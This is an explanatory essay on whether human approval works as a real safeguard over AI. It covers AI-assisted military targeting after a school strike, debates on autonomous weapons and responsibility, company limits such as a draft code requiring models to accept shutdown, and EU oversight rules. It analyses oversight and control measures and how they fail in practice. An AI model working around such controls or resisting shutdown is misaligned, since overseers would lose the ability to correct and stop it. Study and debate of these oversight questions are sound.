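Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute a strike on a school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

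AI's share of the blame is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and Hehir found that most of the blame had fallen on human error. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The public still does not know whether software or a person first proposed the target, how old the information about the building was, who approved the strike, or what that person saw. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

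Human review could have been more than a formality even at a thousand targets in a day. That rate averages one target every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each one. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour per target, and military planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war.

Even if the Pentagon's assurance is true and an officer looked at this target and approved it, the officer could judge only the information available. If the file described the whole site as a naval base, nothing on the screen may have suggested a school, and a careful officer could have approved the strike in good faith. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure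 control.

Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that the remedy might be more automation. Software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to check. The software would then supply context that the person lacked, which reverses the usual argument for human judgement.

The strike is weak evidence about AI until more facts come out. It is better evidence against treating "a human decides" as a safeguard in itself, because either that assurance was false in this case or a human did decide and the children still died.

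### Who answers for a death

Some people would want a human to decide even if machines chose targets more accurately, because somebody should answer for the deaths. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave a well-known version of this argument in 2007. Simplified a little, it goes:

1. A war is just only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. An autonomous weapon may kill civilians through a choice that nobody intended or could predict.
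3. Blaming the programmers would be unfair if they warned that this could happen, and so would blaming the commander, who could not control the choice.
4. Nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
5. So nobody is responsible, and using such a weapon is wrong.

The third step is the weakest. An officer who releases a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable gambles with other people's lives, and people are often blamed for such gambles. Someone who fires a gun into a dark building, for example, is still to blame even though they did not choose whom to hit.

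Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness, and a commander who reasonably trusted a well-tested weapon had none of these. The same is true of an officer who reasonably trusted a file that turned out to be wrong, so this gap in responsibility also exists without autonomous weapons. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody is guilty of a crime. This would compensate families but would not hold any individual responsible.

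Sparrow's first premise also implies that a campaign that wrongly kills more civilians can be preferable to one that kills fewer. Suppose human-controlled strikes would wrongly kill ten civilians, with an officer answerable for each death, while autonomous weapons would kill five, with nobody answerable. The premise favours the human-controlled strikes, which is hard to justify to the five extra people they kill. A defender can reply that armies take less care when nobody is answerable, so autonomous weapons might kill more than five. That is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on how armies behave.

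Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that someone must approve each strike. An approver with thirty seconds and a short summary may be only a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. It might be fairer to hold the general who decided that thirty seconds was enough responsible.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it. They argued that having a person press a button is neither enough for control nor always necessary, and proposed two conditions for meaningful control.

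The first is tracking, which means that the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander attacks a position because the soldiers there are fighting, a weapon that tracks this reason will hold its fire when they surrender. The naked soldier is a harder case because people disagree about what the reasons require.

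The second is tracing, which means that what the system does must be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Similarly, drunk drivers may have no real control at the moment of a crash, but they are responsible for it because they chose to drink and drive.

A system with a human in the loop can fail both conditions. For example, software might flag any group of men near a truck, and an officer might approve its suggestions without knowing how it chooses targets. The software doesn't respond to the reason for the attack, and the officer doesn't understand the software. A system could also meet both conditions without a person approving each shot.

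Tracking is largely the argument from context in another form, so it will become easier to satisfy as machines improve. Tracing may become harder to satisfy, because fewer people will understand the machines.

The conditions can be criticised as vague, since a designer, a general and a minister may have different reasons, and understanding comes in degrees. But an inspector could test whether parts of them are met, for example by staging a surrender in front of the weapon's sensors or by asking operators to predict when the weapon will fail. The inspector would learn more from these tests than from checking whether somebody clicked "approve".

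### When there is no time to ask

The case for delegation is strongest in missile defence. Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile 25 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. The crew have about 83 seconds. If eight missiles arrive together, the crew have about ten seconds for each, or between three and four if the missiles fly three times as fast.

Directive 3000.09 exempts autonomous weapons from the special senior review if they defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. The exemption is fairly narrow. The targets must be objects such as missiles, an operator must be able to intervene, and the weapon must still allow appropriate human judgement.

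Here the captain makes the judgement in advance, and little is lost because very few things fly at a warship at that speed for innocent reasons. The decision will nearly always suit the situation when it arises. Mistakes can be disastrous, as when Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft in 2003, but waiting for approval could mean losing the ship.

The argument from speed is weaker in the new targeting doctrine, which applies it much more broadly. An attacker can usually choose when to strike, and the school in Minab could not move. Hitting a thousand targets before the enemy can react is a real advantage, but an army can also get it by reviewing targets earlier or employing more reviewers. Jamming is a better reason for autonomy in attack, because a drone that has lost its link cannot receive a decision from a human operator.

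### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a treaty that restricts especially harmful conventional weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked governments to use a review conference that November to begin negotiating binding rules. It made arguments about both ability and responsibility, warning that the weapons could attack indiscriminately and weaken accountability.

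The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The treaty's 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

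The Red Cross objects that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable. The United States argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Both could be right, since a weapon can do better on average and still fail badly in unusual situations, as driverless cars might. Even if better testing settled this disagreement, the one about responsibility would remain.

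### Limits set by AI companies

Companies have started to set their own limits. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked to use their models for "all lawful purposes". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts that Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

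Amodei gave reliability as his reason for the second refusal. He said such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. His use of "today" suggests that this objection could stop applying if the systems improve, unlike the objection that a machine should never make the decision to kill.

In February 2026 Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the company designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A district court sided with it in March, but an appeals court denied its request for a stay in April. By late October the company had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Under the June memorandum, agencies must also make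 sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on.

The Pentagon has a point about who should be in charge. Soldiers need to know that a supplier won't switch off their equipment during a battle, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But this doesn't refute Amodei's claim, because a lawful use can still be unreliable. The dispute was also partly about future uses, since the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

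Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). More capable models therefore get no exemption. Models must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. They must also accept shutdown, though this makes them safer only if somebody notices that they need shutting down. The draft was not yet in use for training, and a revised version is due to guide development from 2027.

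### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a more detailed rule on human oversight, but the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The rule, Article 14, applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and border control, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Cars and civil drones mostly come under separate safety laws.

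The first paragraph requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The second defines the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Under the third, oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

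The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Failures may be too rare to learn from |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | People can think they have checked when they haven't |
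| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A convincing explanation can be wrong |
| (d) | Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | This takes time and an employer's support |
| (e) | Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Some systems have no safe way to stop quickly |

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and the drafters deserve credit for taking the research seriously. But clause (b) requires only awareness of the bias, and reviewers who know about it still miss errors.

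Under the fifth paragraph, nobody may act on a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. The second reviewer adds much less when both make the same mistake, for example because the photograph is blurry. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst harm.

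Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these rules rely almost entirely on the argument from ability. The overseer is there to reduce harm, and the rules are meant to make that possible. The Act doesn't include a test of whether overseers succeed, although a regulator could base one on the word "effectively".

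Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Reviews that exist only on paper

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such decisions, the person affected can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. A nominal human review can weaken these protections.

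Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a token human review may be enough to avoid it. Suppose a bank's software rejects 600 loan applications a day, and the bank pays a clerk to confirm them, which leaves 48 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The bank can argue that a human took part in every decision, so Article 22 does not apply and rejected applicants have no right under it to a proper human review.

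Regulators and courts have narrowed this gap. European data-protection authorities advise that token human involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers was little more than symbolic. The same year, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

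An applicant will still find it hard to prove that a review was only a formality. A clerk who confirms all 600 rejections may not be checking them, or the software may have been right every time. It is more useful to know what the clerk could see, how long each case took, and what happened to the last clerk who overruled the software, but only the bank has that information.
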